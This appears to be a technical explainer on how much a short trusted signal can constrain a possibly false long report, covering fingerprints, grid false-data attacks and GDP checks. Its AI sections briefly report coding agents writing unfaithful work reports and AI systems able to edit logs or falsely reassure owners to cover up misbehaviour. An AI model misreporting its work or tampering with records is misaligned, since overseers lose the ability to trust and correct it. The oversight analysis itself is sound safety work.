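# How much a small trusted signal can constrain a large untrusted report

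## The basic situation and the terms used to describe it

Verification with a small trusted signal is the problem of deciding how much of a long account to believe when its author may lie and the reader can check it only against a short observation that the author cannot fake. An auditor faces this problem when checking a company's books against a single bank balance. A customer faces it when paying a cloud computing company to process data that the customer has no room to store. Most of the mathematics comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers have studied since the 1980s how a weak but honest checker can verify the claims of a powerful and possibly dishonest party.

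That literature calls the party that supplies the account the *prover* and the party that must decide what to believe the *verifier*. The plainer words *reporter* and *overseer* name the same two parties and apply more easily to people, companies and AI systems. A reporter may give a false report through carelessness or fraud, and a good check should catch both.

### A ledger with a million entries

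Suppose an agency collects payment on 1,000,000 invoices for a client. At the end of the year, the agency hands over a ledger with one yes/no entry per invoice, recording whether the customer paid. The agency is the reporter and the client is the overseer. The client cannot contact a million customers, but it has about 20 bits of information on who really paid, from a source the agency cannot edit. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question.

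The true ledger, or *true state*, is a string *x* of *n* = 1,000,000 ones and zeros. The *report* is another string *y* of the same length, and it is true if *y* = *x*. The *trusted signal* *s* is whatever the overseer observes about the true ledger, so *s* = *f*(*x*) for some rule *f*. There are 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible ledgers, a number with 301,030 digits, while a 20-bit signal can distinguish at most 1,048,576 cases.

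The client could get its 20 bits in different ways. The bank could supply the total number of paid invoices, a figure between 0 and 1,000,000 that just fits into 20 bits. The client could telephone 20 random customers and get one bit from each. This is a *spot check*, a comparison of the report with the truth at a few randomly chosen places. Or a program with access to the bank's full records could compute a *fingerprint* of the true ledger, a short value calculated from the whole text by a rule that rarely gives two different texts the same value.

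The overseer compares the signal with the report using a *consistency check*, a rule that takes *y* and *s* and returns either "accept" or "reject". Some checks also compare parts of the report with each other. If the signal is the bank's total, the overseer adds up the yes entries in the agency's ledger and checks whether the two totals agree.

The reporter's *remaining freedom* is the set of false reports that would pass such a check. If the true entries in a ledger of four invoices are yes, no, yes, no, the bank's total is 2. Six of the 16 possible ledgers contain exactly two yes entries. One of the six is true, and the agency could submit any of the other five and still pass the check. The remaining freedom is therefore five ledgers, or about 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 5). Without the bank's total, it would be 15 ledgers, or about 3.9 bits.

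### Completeness and soundness error

An overseer could avoid every false report by rejecting everything, and could avoid every unfair rejection by accepting everything. A useful check has to do well on both counts, so the theory measures them separately. Thaler (2015), in *Stream Verification*, surveyed the methods by which a client with little memory can check the work of an untrusted service provider, and the definitions in that survey adapt easily to the ledger:

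- *Completeness*: a true report passes the check, always or with high probability, whatever the true ledger happens to be.
- *Soundness error*: the highest probability with which any false report passes the check, whatever the true ledger happens to be and whatever strategy the reporter follows.

By design, completeness requires only that an honest reporter have some way to succeed, while soundness must hold against every way of cheating, including ways nobody has thought of yet. The probabilities come from the overseer's own random choices, such as which customers to telephone, so the overseer doesn't need to estimate how honest the agency is. In *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams*, Thaler (2014) gives the verifier a private random string *r* and defines both kinds of error as probabilities over *r*. The soundness error of a check on the ledger is the smallest number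 *ε* such that, for every *x* and every false *y* that the reporter might submit, the probability over *r* that the check accepts *y* is at most *ε*. Thaler's survey requires success with probability at least 2/3 on true claims and a soundness error of at most 1/3, though both thresholds are conventions.

Remaining freedom and soundness error measure different things, and a check with no randomness shows why one needs both. In the four-invoice example, the agency can look at the bank's total, pick one of the five false ledgers that match it, and pass with certainty. The soundness error is therefore 1, the worst possible value, even though the check rules out ten of the 15 false ledgers. When the overseer draws a secret *r*, the set of false ledgers that would pass depends on the draw, and the agency has to choose its ledger without knowing *r*. The soundness error is then the probability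 that the agency's best choice passes.

The word "false" leaves two more choices open. The first is how much of the ledger the overseer cares about. It may want every entry to be right, or it may tolerate a few errors and worry only if, say, 10,000 entries are wrong. It may also want the answer to just one question, such as whether customer 417,203 paid. Thaler's survey covers a problem of this last kind, called INDEX, in which the verifier sees a string of *n* bits go past, then learns a position *i* and must output the bit at that position.

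The other choice is how much computing power to assume a cheating reporter has. A *statistically sound* method works even if that power is unlimited. If the method works only against cheats whose computing time stays within practical limits (formally, time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size), it is *computationally sound*, so it can rely on tools such as digital signatures, which a sufficiently powerful cheat could forge.

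All of this assumes that the overseer carries out the check correctly. Language models now often act as the overseer, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper on models that question one another's answers, describes how they fall short. A model near the limit of its competence may reject a correct argument, which reduces completeness, or miss the flaw in an incorrect one, which reduces soundness. The paper therefore gives up formal guarantees and measures how well the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

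### What "low bandwidth" can mean

People call an overseer's view narrow, or its bandwidth low, for at least three reasons. These are easy to confuse because they can all lead to the number 20 in the ledger example.

The overseer may receive only a few bits. The bank's total, for example, is 20 bits long, but the bank had to go through all 1,000,000 invoices to produce it, so every invoice affected the total.

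The overseer may look at only a few places in the report. Twenty telephone calls, each checking one of a million invoices, also yield 20 bits, but the other 999,980 invoices don't affect those bits. Work on probabilistically checkable proofs, which a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen bits, measures the checker's effort by the number of bits it reads.

The overseer may also have plenty of trusted information but too little time or attention to use it. The client might have a complete set of bank statements and still be unable to check the whole ledger against it, because a clerk who checks one entry a second, day and night, would need more than eleven days. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a similar problem for people who supervise AI agents. The agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than a person can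 meaningfully review them, and people who must approve one request after another stop examining closely what they approve.

Computer scientists routinely measure these resources separately. Thaler's survey lists the verifier's memory, the total communication, each party's running time and the number of messages as distinct quantities. The distinction matters in the survey's setting, where the verifier sees every item of the data once, as it streams past, but can keep only a small summary.

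### What "trusted" can mean

The word "trusted" also covers more than one property. At a minimum, a trusted signal is one the reporter *cannot alter*. The agency, for example, cannot change the figure on the bank's statement before it reaches the client. This requirement takes work to meet with AI systems. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that anyone who treats an AI system as a possible adversary should regard its transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input. The systems that record and display them then become security-critical, because a log that the agent can edit is part of the agent's report.

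Some signals are also *unpredictable* to the reporter. The agency knows how many customers paid, so it can work out the bank's total in advance, but it does not know which 20 customers the client will telephone. A signal can lose this unpredictability through use. Thaler points out that in most interactive methods for checking data streams, the verifier reveals its secret random choices to the prover during the exchange, so each secret can be used for only one question.

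The property people most often take for granted is that the reporter *cannot influence what the signal measures*. Suppose the bank counts incoming payments, and the agency sends in a few thousand small payments of its own. The bank's figure is unaltered and still correctly counts payments, but it is no longer a count of customers who paid. This is *tampering*, which means action by the reporter that changes what the trusted signal shows without changing the truth it stands for. The signal then no longer equals *f*(*x*), so any guarantee that depends on that equation no longer holds.

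Theoretical work often assumes this cannot happen. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the training of AI systems by human judges who see only part of what a system did. They assume that what the judges see depends on the state of the world and not directly on the system's actions. They note that this assumption does not cover an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that their value is rising.

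### Why the question matters for AI systems

An AI agent is a model that can run programs, edit files and use other tools over many steps. Its relationship to its user is much like the agency's relationship to its client. The true state is everything the agent did and the condition it left things in. The report is the summary it writes at the end. Few users look at the detail between the two.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers typed about 229,000 prompts and the agents made 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine for every prompt. Each tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or running a command. In 41 per cent of the sessions, the agent wrote virtually all the code that the developer kept. The longest 0.1 per cent of the agents' uninterrupted stretches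 of work each lasted almost an hour or more. These developers had opted into public logging and were probably early adopters, so the proportions may not hold for programmers in general.

Users also approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks permission for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for beginners, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still watching. That may well be right, but a person who steps in only when something looks wrong depends heavily on what they can see, and much of that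 comes from the agent.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that because developers rarely follow each action, the agent's own report often becomes the primary account of what it changed and established, both for the developer and for any agent that later picks up the work. Some of these reports are false, and their errors can carry over into later work.

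The overseer of an agent usually has some trusted signal. It may be an *independent record*, an account of events written by something the reporter does not control, such as a log kept by a separate machine or the result of a test that the agent did not run itself. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word *monitorability* for how much an overseer can learn from such material. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence.

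Lang and colleagues describe the same situation with a mathematical model similar to the ledger. The AI system sees the full state of its environment. The human sees only an observation computed from that state, and several states can produce the same observation. The human cannot tell those states apart, just as the client with the bank's total cannot tell apart two ledgers with the same number of yes entries.

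An agent's summary is harder to check than a ledger. A program can test any of the ledger's million claims because they are separate and in a fixed format. The summary consists of sentences such as "the login bug is fixed", and somebody has to decide what facts would make such a sentence true before any signal can count as evidence for or against it.

### Four questions about any mechanism

Overseers have many ways to use a small trusted signal. Four questions bring out most of the differences between them.

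*Does the reporter know the check before it commits?* A *commitment* is a step after which the reporter can't change its claim unnoticed, such as handing over a signed copy of the ledger. If the agency learns which 20 customers the client will telephone before it fills in its ledger, it can take care to get those 20 entries right, but it can't do this if it must sign the ledger first. The client makes the same calls and gets the same 20 bits in both cases, and only the order of events differs.

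Trusted sources differ in how much of the truth they depend on. The bank's total depends on every invoice, but the telephone calls cover only 20. A single false entry changes the comparison with the total, but the client may not ask about that invoice by telephone. However, each call gives one fact exactly, whereas the total combines a million facts into one number.

The report's structure affects how easily the overseer can catch a false entry. In the plain ledger, the agency can change one entry without changing the others. The client might instead demand a running total on every page, the date of each payment, or a breakdown by region that has to add up. A false entry then forces changes elsewhere, giving the overseer more places to look for contradictions. Checking is also easier in some formats than others, since a computer can add up a million entries almost instantly, but prose has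 to be read and interpreted.

Completeness and soundness error describe the chance of catching a false report, but not what the reporter loses if caught. An agency that is allowed to correct its ledger and resubmit it has little reason to fear a failed check, but one that would forfeit the contract and its fees for the year must weigh that loss, multiplied by the probability of detection, against what it hoped to gain by lying.

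## A fixed signal that the reporter knows in advance

The simplest trusted signal measures the same thing every time, by a rule the reporter knows. An example is the bank's total of paid invoices, which the agency can work out in advance. A short counting argument shows that such a signal does little to constrain a reporter who can lie about every detail.

### The counting bound

Suppose a fixed rule *f* turns the true ledger *x* into a signal of *b* bits. There are only *2^b* possible signals, so the rule sorts all possible ledgers into at most *2^b* classes, where ledgers in the same class give the same signal. If the agency submits a false ledger *y* from the same class as *x*, the client holds *y* and *f*(*x*). Since *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), the client would hold the same material if *y* were true and the agency had reported it honestly. A check that always accepts true reports must therefore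 accept *y* even when it is false. Tossing coins after the report arrives doesn't help, because the probability of acceptance is the same in both cases.

A liar can therefore choose any report in the right class. There are *2^n* possible ledgers, so the average class holds at least *2^(n−b)* of them. Some classes may be much smaller, but for any number *k*, the classes with fewer than *2^(n−b−k)* members together hold less than one in *2^k* of all ledgers. With a million entries, a 20-bit signal and *k* = 10, the agency can choose from at least *2^999,970* ledgers for at least 1,023 of every 1,024 possible true ledgers. Better design of *f* cannot change this. The argument applies only if the agency knows *f* when it writes its report, so it doesn't cover secret or random rules.

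### What the bank's total leaves open and what it settles

The size of the class, meaning the number of ledgers that match the bank's total, depends on how many customers paid. If *k* of the million paid, it is the number of ways to choose *k* customers out of a million.

| Customers who really paid | Size of the matching class, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (only the true ledger matches) |
| 1 | 19.9 |
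| 10,000 | about 80,785 |
| 500,000 | about 999,990 |

The bottom row is the worst case. About one ledger in 1,253 has exactly 500,000 yes entries, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,253 is 10.3, so the total removes only about 10 of the million bits of freedom. The total takes 20 bits to write down, but it rules out comparatively little because a total near one half is unsurprising. The agency would pass even if it got every entry wrong by listing each customer who paid as unpaid and each customer who did not pay as paid.

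Yet the same total settles any claim that depends only on the count. If the agency earns $2 for each paid invoice, the client knows the exact fee. It also knows whether more than 90 per cent of customers paid. The signal settles a claim if the claim has the same truth value for every ledger in the class.

The bank's total partly constrains what the agency can claim about one part of the ledger. Suppose the total is 700,000 payments and one region has 400,000 of the invoices. The other regions have 600,000 invoices, so at least 100,000 payments must have come from this region. The agency can claim any figure from 100,000 to 400,000 for the region and still pass. The total can't establish whether a particular customer paid unless everybody paid or nobody did.

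To match the bank's total, the agency must falsely mark one customer as unpaid for each customer it falsely marks as paid. It can't inflate its fee this way, but it can shield a friend who owes money at the expense of somebody who has already paid. That person may well complain when the reminder arrives, but it would be the complaint, not the bank's total, that exposed the lie.

### Confirming a median with two counters

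The client can learn more from a small count if the agency has to make its claim first. Thaler describes a method, due to Amit Chakrabarti and colleagues, for checking a claimed median, the middle value of a list sorted by size. Suppose the client wants the median payment but sees each payment only once, in no particular order, and cannot store them all. Without help, it would need memory roughly proportional to the size of the problem, as it would for exact answers to many other basic questions about a stream.

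In the method, the reporter names a value *τ* before the stream begins. The client keeps two counters, one for payments below *τ* and one for payments above it. At the end, the client accepts *τ* if neither counter exceeds half the number of payments.

For example, suppose the payments are 7, 3, 9, 4 and 8. If the reporter names 7 as the median, the client counts two payments below it and two above. Both counts are under 2.5, half the number of payments, so the client accepts. If the reporter names 8, the client counts three below and rejects. With an odd number of payments, every false value fails because more than half of the payments must lie on one side of it. If the number is even, any value between the two middle payments passes, and all of these count as medians. The soundness error is zero, even though the reporter knows what the client will count. For a million payments, each counter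 needs 20 bits.

All of this is consistent with the counting bound. The reporter supplied a single number and the counters confirmed it, but a false statement about any particular payment would go unnoticed.

The reporter has to know the median before the client starts reading, which is realistic only if the reporter already holds the data. Chakrabarti and colleagues also proved a limit for a reporter that cannot look ahead and sends its material without taking questions. The length of its message multiplied by the client's memory must be at least of order *n*, the number of different values a payment can take. If payments can take a million values, then, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a client with 1,000 bits of memory needs a message of about 1,000 bits, and a client with 20 bits needs a message of about 50,000. Chakrabarti and colleagues found methods that come close to this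 limit.

### Protected meters on a power grid

Many reports consist of measured quantities, such as voltages or tonnages, so it makes sense to count measurements instead of bits. Let the true state *x* be a list of *n* numbers, and let each trusted measurement be a weighted sum of them. Then *r* measurements give the signal *s* = *Ax*, where *A* is a table of weights with *r* rows and *n* columns. The measurements are *independent* if none can be calculated from the others.

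A false report has the form *x* + *c*, where *c* is the error. It passes if *A*(*x* + *c*) = *Ax*, which means *Ac* = 0. By the rank-nullity theorem, the errors that satisfy this equation form a space of *n* − *r* dimensions, so each independent trusted measurement removes exactly one dimension. An error that passes can be arbitrarily large, because any multiple of it also passes.

Engineers have studied this situation closely for electricity grids. A grid operator needs to know the *phase angle* at each bus (a point where lines meet, such as a substation). The angle measures how far the voltage wave at that bus is ahead of or behind the wave at a reference bus, and differences in angle drive the flow of power. The operator usually estimates the angles from power meter readings. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) uses a simplified model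 in which the readings are *z* = *Hθ* + *e*, where *θ* is the list of unknown angles, *H* describes the network and *e* is random noise. The operator's software finds the angles that best fit the readings and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch exceeds a threshold.

This catches broken meters, since a random fault usually makes a reading inconsistent with the others, but it fails against an attacker who knows the network and can alter enough of the readings. The attacker chooses false angles *θ* + *c* and adds *Hc* to the readings, which then fit the false angles exactly as well as the original readings fitted the true ones. Bi and Zhang cite an experiment in which such an attack shifted the output of a state-of-the-art system by more than 50 per cent without setting off the alarm.

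In the terms used for the ledger, the attacker is the reporter, the readings it can change are the report, and the readings from meters the operator has physically secured are the trusted signal. An error *c* goes undetected only if it leaves every secured reading unchanged. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proved that protecting a set of "basic" measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. A basic set has as many independent measurements as there are unknown angles, so it determines the whole state.

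A five-bus network from Bi and Zhang illustrates this. Bus 1 is the reference, which leaves four unknown angles, and the network has six meters. Suppose the true angles at buses 2 to 5 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4, there is no noise, and the operator has secured meters 1, 2 and 4. The attacker wants the operator to believe that the angle at bus 3 is −0.1.

| Meter | Quantity measured | Secured? | True reading | Reading after the attack |
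|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flow from bus 1 to bus 2 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | flow from bus 2 to bus 4 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | flow from bus 5 to bus 3 | no | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | flow from bus 4 to bus 5 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | net supply at bus 3 | no | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 6 | net supply at bus 4 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The attacker has to falsify only two readings. Bus 3 draws 0.1 units of power from the grid, but the operator concludes that it is supplying 0.3, and all six readings are exactly consistent with one another. The three secured meters determine the angles at buses 2, 4 and 5, leaving only the angle at bus 3 undetermined. Securing meter 3 as well would determine that angle too.

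Protection also depends on which meters are secured. If the operator secured meters 3, 4 and 5 instead, the attacker would still have one dimension of freedom, but could now use it to shift all four angles by the same amount by falsifying meter 1 alone. This arrangement therefore protects none of the angles, although the first protected three with the same number of secured meters. Bi and Zhang proved in general that secured meters protect a set of angles if and only if the operator could work out those angles from the secured meters alone.

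To rule out every undetectable attack on a grid with *N* buses, the operator must secure at least *N* − 1 meters, because the grid has that many unknown angles. On a large grid, that can mean several hundred. In *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018) studied a standard 14-bus test network with 17 meters and found that the operator would have to protect 13 of them. But if the operator can assume that the attacker can falsify no more than two meters, protecting three is enough.

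An operator could also protect only the most important buses, but this may still require many secured meters. On the same 14-bus network with a different arrangement of meters, Bi and Zhang found that protecting two angles took eight secured meters, because the operator needs a connected chain of measurements from each bus back to the reference. A newer instrument, the phasor measurement unit, measures the angle at a bus directly, so one secured unit protects the angle at that bus.

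### Official growth figures and night-time lights

Outside engineering, an overseer rarely knows the exact rule that links the signal to the truth. Economists face this problem when they check governments' figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Governments have reasons to exaggerate growth, and outsiders cannot measure the whole economy again themselves, but they can see how brightly the country shines at night. Economic activity produces light, and a government would find it hard to fake that light over a whole country.

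*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses this signal to compare autocracies with democracies. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. They combine average brightness measured by American weather satellites, GDP figures from the World Bank and Freedom House's ratings of civil and political freedom.

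The method compares *elasticities*, the percentage changes in reported GDP that go with a 1 per cent change in light, so it doesn't require knowing any country's true GDP. As a simplification, suppose that 1 per cent more light goes with *β* per cent of true growth everywhere. If democracies report honestly and autocracies multiply their true growth by 1 + *σ*, the measured elasticity will be *β* in democracies and (1 + *σ*)*β* in autocracies. Dividing the second by the first gives 1 + *σ*. Martinez found a higher elasticity in autocracies and estimated *σ* at about 0.35, which means an autocracy with true growth of 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent.

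A higher elasticity does not necessarily mean lying, because the link between light and production may differ between countries. Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026), in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, compared satellite images with local economic data in five countries. At the finest scale, production or income rose almost in proportion to light in Italy and the United States, and roughly so in Brazil, but the elasticity was well below one in Indonesia and Kenya. If national growth followed the same pattern, the elasticity would tend to be lower in poor autocracies, which would hide exaggeration. However, differences between districts may not be a good guide to changes over time.

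Noise in the signal could also produce a gap. Fiaschi and colleagues show that when light is an imperfect measure of activity, the estimated elasticity at the finest scale shrinks from its true value *μ* to *μ*(1 − *κ*), where *κ* is noise as a share of noise and real variation combined. If *κ* were 40 per cent in democracies and 19 per cent in autocracies, the estimated elasticity would be 35 per cent higher in autocracies, even with no false figures. *κ* could differ even if the amount of noise were the same, because it is also higher where real activity varies less.

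Weak statistical offices could be a more innocent explanation for Martinez's result, but only if their mistakes got larger as growth increased. *Illuminating Economic Growth* (Hu and Yao, 2019), an International Monetary Fund working paper, allows the error in official GDP to depend on a country's statistical capacity. Random mistakes in the GDP figures, however, would scatter the data without making the slope steeper.

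Martinez checked many of these alternatives in an earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2018), and the gap persisted after controls for economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification. The gap was also wider in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for some foreign aid, when a government has more to gain from a good figure. This timing is the best evidence for deliberate exaggeration, since street lighting and the skill of statisticians would not normally change at those times.

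The 35 per cent figure may be too low. In a working paper that also uses night lights, Ho Fai Chan and colleagues found signs that democracies overstate growth too, and that governments gain popularity afterwards. If democracies do overstate growth, Martinez's baseline is inflated and autocracies exaggerate by more than 35 per cent. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show that any particular government exaggerates. For example, *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) used night lights to weight various Chinese economic indicators, and its results were consistent with growth higher than the official rate.

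### Choosing a coarse signal

An overseer who can get only a coarse signal should choose it based on the decision it has to make. When half the customers have paid, a fixed list of 20 invoices that the agency knows the client will look up leaves slightly less freedom than the bank's total, 999,980 bits against 999,990. But with the list, the agency has to get only those 20 entries right. The total is far more useful to a client who has to pay a fee per paid invoice, because every ledger that matches the total gives the same fee. If the client instead has to decide whether to sue one particular customer, the total is almost no use, and the client only needs to look up that customer's invoice.

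If two decisions matter, separate totals for smaller groups may serve both. Suppose the client's invoices fall into 50 regions of 20,000 each. A trusted count for each region takes 15 bits, so all 50 take 750 bits. Nearly all of the ledger's million bits remain free, but the agency can no longer move payments between regions, and the client can safely decide which regional offices to close.

The signal's errors should also be unrelated to the report's errors. Henderson and colleagues (2012) make this assumption in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, where they combine satellite data on night lights with national accounts. They found that the lights add little where the accounts are good, but that the best estimate of growth for countries with the worst accounts gives the two about equal weight. If a satellite estimate had been calibrated against inflated official figures, it would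 be inflated too, so its agreement with those figures would not be evidence that they were accurate.

A noisy signal lets more false reports pass, because an overseer who wants to accept honest reports has to allow for the noise. Suppose the bank's total may be off by 1,000 in either direction, so the client accepts any ledger within 1,000 of it. If the bank's figure is 1,000 too high and the agency knows the figure, the agency can report 2,000 payments that never took place. At $2 each, that is $4,000 in unearned fees. On a power grid, the same allowance lets small errors through even in directions that the secured meters cover. Averaging several readings would narrow the margin if their errors were independent, but it would not reduce an error that every reading shares. Whether a better signal is worth buying depends on how much the remaining lies could cost, so a client that would lose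 at most $4,000 has little reason to spend $10,000 on an exact count.

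## A secret fingerprint of the whole truth

The counting bound for a fixed signal holds because the agency knows the rule *f* and can look for a false ledger that gives the right value. The client can instead draw the rule at random from a large family and keep it secret until the agency has handed over its ledger. Each rule still gives the same value to an enormous number of ledgers, but the agency no longer knows which ones. A signal of a few dozen bits can then expose any false ledger with near certainty, even if only one entry in a million is wrong.

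### Turning the ledger into a polynomial

The standard way to do this treats the ledger as a polynomial. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and use the entries as coefficients:

*X(r) = x₁r + x₂r² + x₃r³ + … + xₙrⁿ*

The calculation is modulo a prime number *p*, keeping only the remainder after division by *p*, so the result never takes more bits than *p* does. The client picks a random point *r* from 0 to *p* − 1. A trusted program at the bank, which can read the true payment records, computes the fingerprint *v* = *X(r)*. When the agency submits its ledger *y*, the client computes *Y(r)* in the same way and accepts the ledger if the result equals *v*.

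A true ledger always passes. If *y* is false, the difference *X* − *Y* is a polynomial of degree at most *n* with at least one nonzero coefficient. The false ledger passes only if *r* is a root of this polynomial, a point where it equals zero. Such a polynomial has at most *n* roots, even modulo a prime, so the false ledger passes at no more than *n* of the *p* possible points. Since the agency has to choose *y* without knowing *r*, the soundness error is at most *n/p*.

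With a million entries and the prime *p* = 2^61 − 1, the error is at most about 4 in 10^13. The fingerprint takes 61 bits, and the client needs another 61 to remember the point. For a ledger a thousand times longer, the fingerprint and the point would each need only ten more bits to keep the same error.

The four-invoice ledger yes, no, yes, no becomes *r + r³*. A ledger with every entry wrong becomes *r² + r⁴*. Modulo 101, the two formulas agree only at the points 0, 1, 10 and 91, so this false ledger passes with probability 4/101, exactly the bound *n/p*. If the client had drawn *r* = 7, the true ledger's fingerprint would be 47 and the false ledger's would be 26. At *r* = 1 the formula adds up the yes entries, so the bank's total is a fingerprint taken at a point everyone knows.

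A mismatch shows that the ledger contains an error, but not which entries are wrong or how many are. If the bank still has its records, the client can ask for a fingerprint of the first half of the ledger, find a half that contains an error, and keep halving it. Finding one wrong entry this way takes about 20 more fingerprints, or 1,220 bits. The check also rejects a ledger even if its only error is an honest typing mistake.

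### If the agency learns the point

The guarantee disappears if the agency learns *r* before it commits to a ledger. Changing entry *i* from no to yes adds *r^i* to the fingerprint, and the opposite change subtracts it, so the agency needs changes whose effects cancel. There are about 4 × 10^22 ways to choose four entries from a million, and for a typical point roughly one in *p* of them leaves the fingerprint unchanged. The agency therefore has about 18,000 ways to falsify just four entries undetected. To find one, it could take 100,000 of the entries, compute the effect of changing each of the five billion pairs, and look for two pairs that cancel. An ordinary server could easily do this. If the agency wants to shield a particular friend, it can make that change first and then look for others to cancel it.

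The client has to guard the value *v* as well. The agency knows the true ledger, so if it sees *v* it can solve *X(r)* = *v* for *r*, which has at most a million solutions among the 2^61 possible points, and usually only a few. A bare rejection reveals far less, because it rules out at most a million points. Even if the client let the agency resubmit a thousand times, the chance of accepting any false ledger would be at most about 4 in 10^10.

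The client doesn't need to keep *r* secret if it draws *r* after the agency has submitted its ledger. The agency can even watch the draw, because it is too late to change anything. But this works only if the bank can still read its records then. If the true data pass by only once, the bank has to know *r* from the start, and somebody has to keep it secret until the ledger is in. Longer methods of questioning a reporter use random points like *r* at many steps.

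### A short trusted code that the liar can overhear

Sometimes the overseer can't keep a secret. In *Tight Bounds for Unconditional Authentication Protocols in the Manual Channel*, Naor, Segev and Smith (2006) studied a setting where the adversary can read everything, including the trusted signal. A sender and receiver share no secret, and the sender wants to transmit a long message over an insecure channel where the adversary can read, delay, block or replace anything. The sender can also transmit one short string over a *manual channel*, where the adversary can read, delay or remove the string but can't alter it.

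A typical case is connecting a new DVD player to a home network. The player shows a short code, which its owner types into a computer. Naor and colleagues consider it reasonable to ask a person to handle 20 or 40 bits this way, but not 160, so the exact length matters.

This is the closest formal match to the ledger problem. The bank is the sender and the client is the receiver. The bank's full record can reach the client only through the agency, which may substitute its own ledger. The bank can also read a short code to the client over the telephone while the agency listens in. How long must the code be to keep the agency's chance of getting a false ledger accepted below a small number *ε*?

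#### Why one message is not enough

If the client only listens, no short code works against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Mashatan and Stinson (2009) prove this in *Practical Unconditionally Secure Two-channel Message Authentication* with a variant of the counting bound. There are fewer short codes than ledgers, so for at least one true ledger, every code the bank could send also fits some false ledger. The agency holds back the bank's record until it has heard the code, finds a false ledger that fits, and always passes. Even if the true ledger is random, the agency succeeds with probability at least 1 minus the number of codes divided by the number of ledgers, which is almost exactly 1 for a 20-bit code and a million invoices.

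Having the bank choose a random point and include it in the code doesn't help. The agency learns the point before it delivers a ledger, so it can tailor a false one to fit.

#### How a reply from the client helps

The client can close this gap by choosing the point itself, after a ledger has arrived. The shortest protocol in Mashatan and Stinson's paper works as follows, in terms of the ledger:

1. The bank sends its ledger *x* and a random number *s*. The agency may replace both.
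2. The client receives some ledger and some number. It then draws a random point *r* and sends it back. The agency may replace this too.
3. The bank computes *X(r)* + *s* with whatever point it received, and reads out the point and the sum over the telephone.
4. The client accepts if the point is the one it drew and the sum fits the ledger and number it received.

The agency can interfere in three orders. It can deliver a false ledger before the client draws *r*, in which case the earlier argument about roots limits its chance to *n/p*. It can get the bank to read out the code early by sending a point of its own, but the code will contain that point, and the client will later draw the same one with probability only 1/*p*. Or it can deliver a false ledger to the client, learn *r*, and then let the bank begin. This order is dangerous if the agency can influence the true ledger's contents, because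 it could arrange for the two ledgers to agree at *r*. The random *s* prevents this because the bank draws it last, and only one of its *p* possible values would make the sums match.

For a million invoices and an error of one in a million, *p* has to be about 10^12, so the code consists of two 40-bit numbers. Naor and colleagues shorten it by repetition. The bank and the client treat the 80-bit code as a new, much shorter message and fingerprint it with their roles switched, rather than reading it out. Each round cuts the length roughly to its logarithm, so a few rounds are enough for any file that could exist. Mashatan and Stinson chose the numbers more carefully for the three-message version. For a message of 147,456 bits and an error of about one in four million, they need a 48-bit code, while the original formulas give 60 bits. Their formula gives 44 bits for the million-invoice ledger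 at an error of one in a million.

#### The bound of about 2 log(1/ε)

With enough rounds, the code needs about 2 log₂(1/*ε*) bits plus a small constant, regardless of the message's length. Naor and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better unless the adversary's computing power is limited. Without such a limit, the code must be longer than 2 log₂(1/*ε*) − 6 bits for all but very short messages, however many rounds the parties use.

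The factor of two arises because the bank and the client each have to make the code unpredictable. If the client contributed too little randomness, the agency could imitate the client to get a code from the bank, and that code would have a good chance of fitting what the client did later. If the bank contributed too little, the agency could imitate the bank in the same way. Each party therefore has to account for about log(1/*ε*) bits of the code. In the four-step protocol, the client contributes the point *r* and the bank contributes the number *s*.

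The code can be shorter if the adversary has limited computing power. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such functions exist, log(1/*ε*) bits are enough. Serge Vaudenay described a three-message protocol with a code of this length in 2005. The sender starts with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, so that the two parties' random contributions can share the same bits of the code without either depending on the other. Naor and colleagues proved that any protocol with a code shorter than 2 log(1/*ε*) − 8 bits implies that one-way functions exist, so the assumption is unavoidable for codes this short.

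| Adversary's highest chance of success | Proven minimum without assumptions | 2 log(1/*ε*) | log(1/*ε*), enough if one-way functions exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 bits | 20 bits | 10 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 34 bits | 40 bits | 20 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 54 bits | 60 bits | 30 bits |

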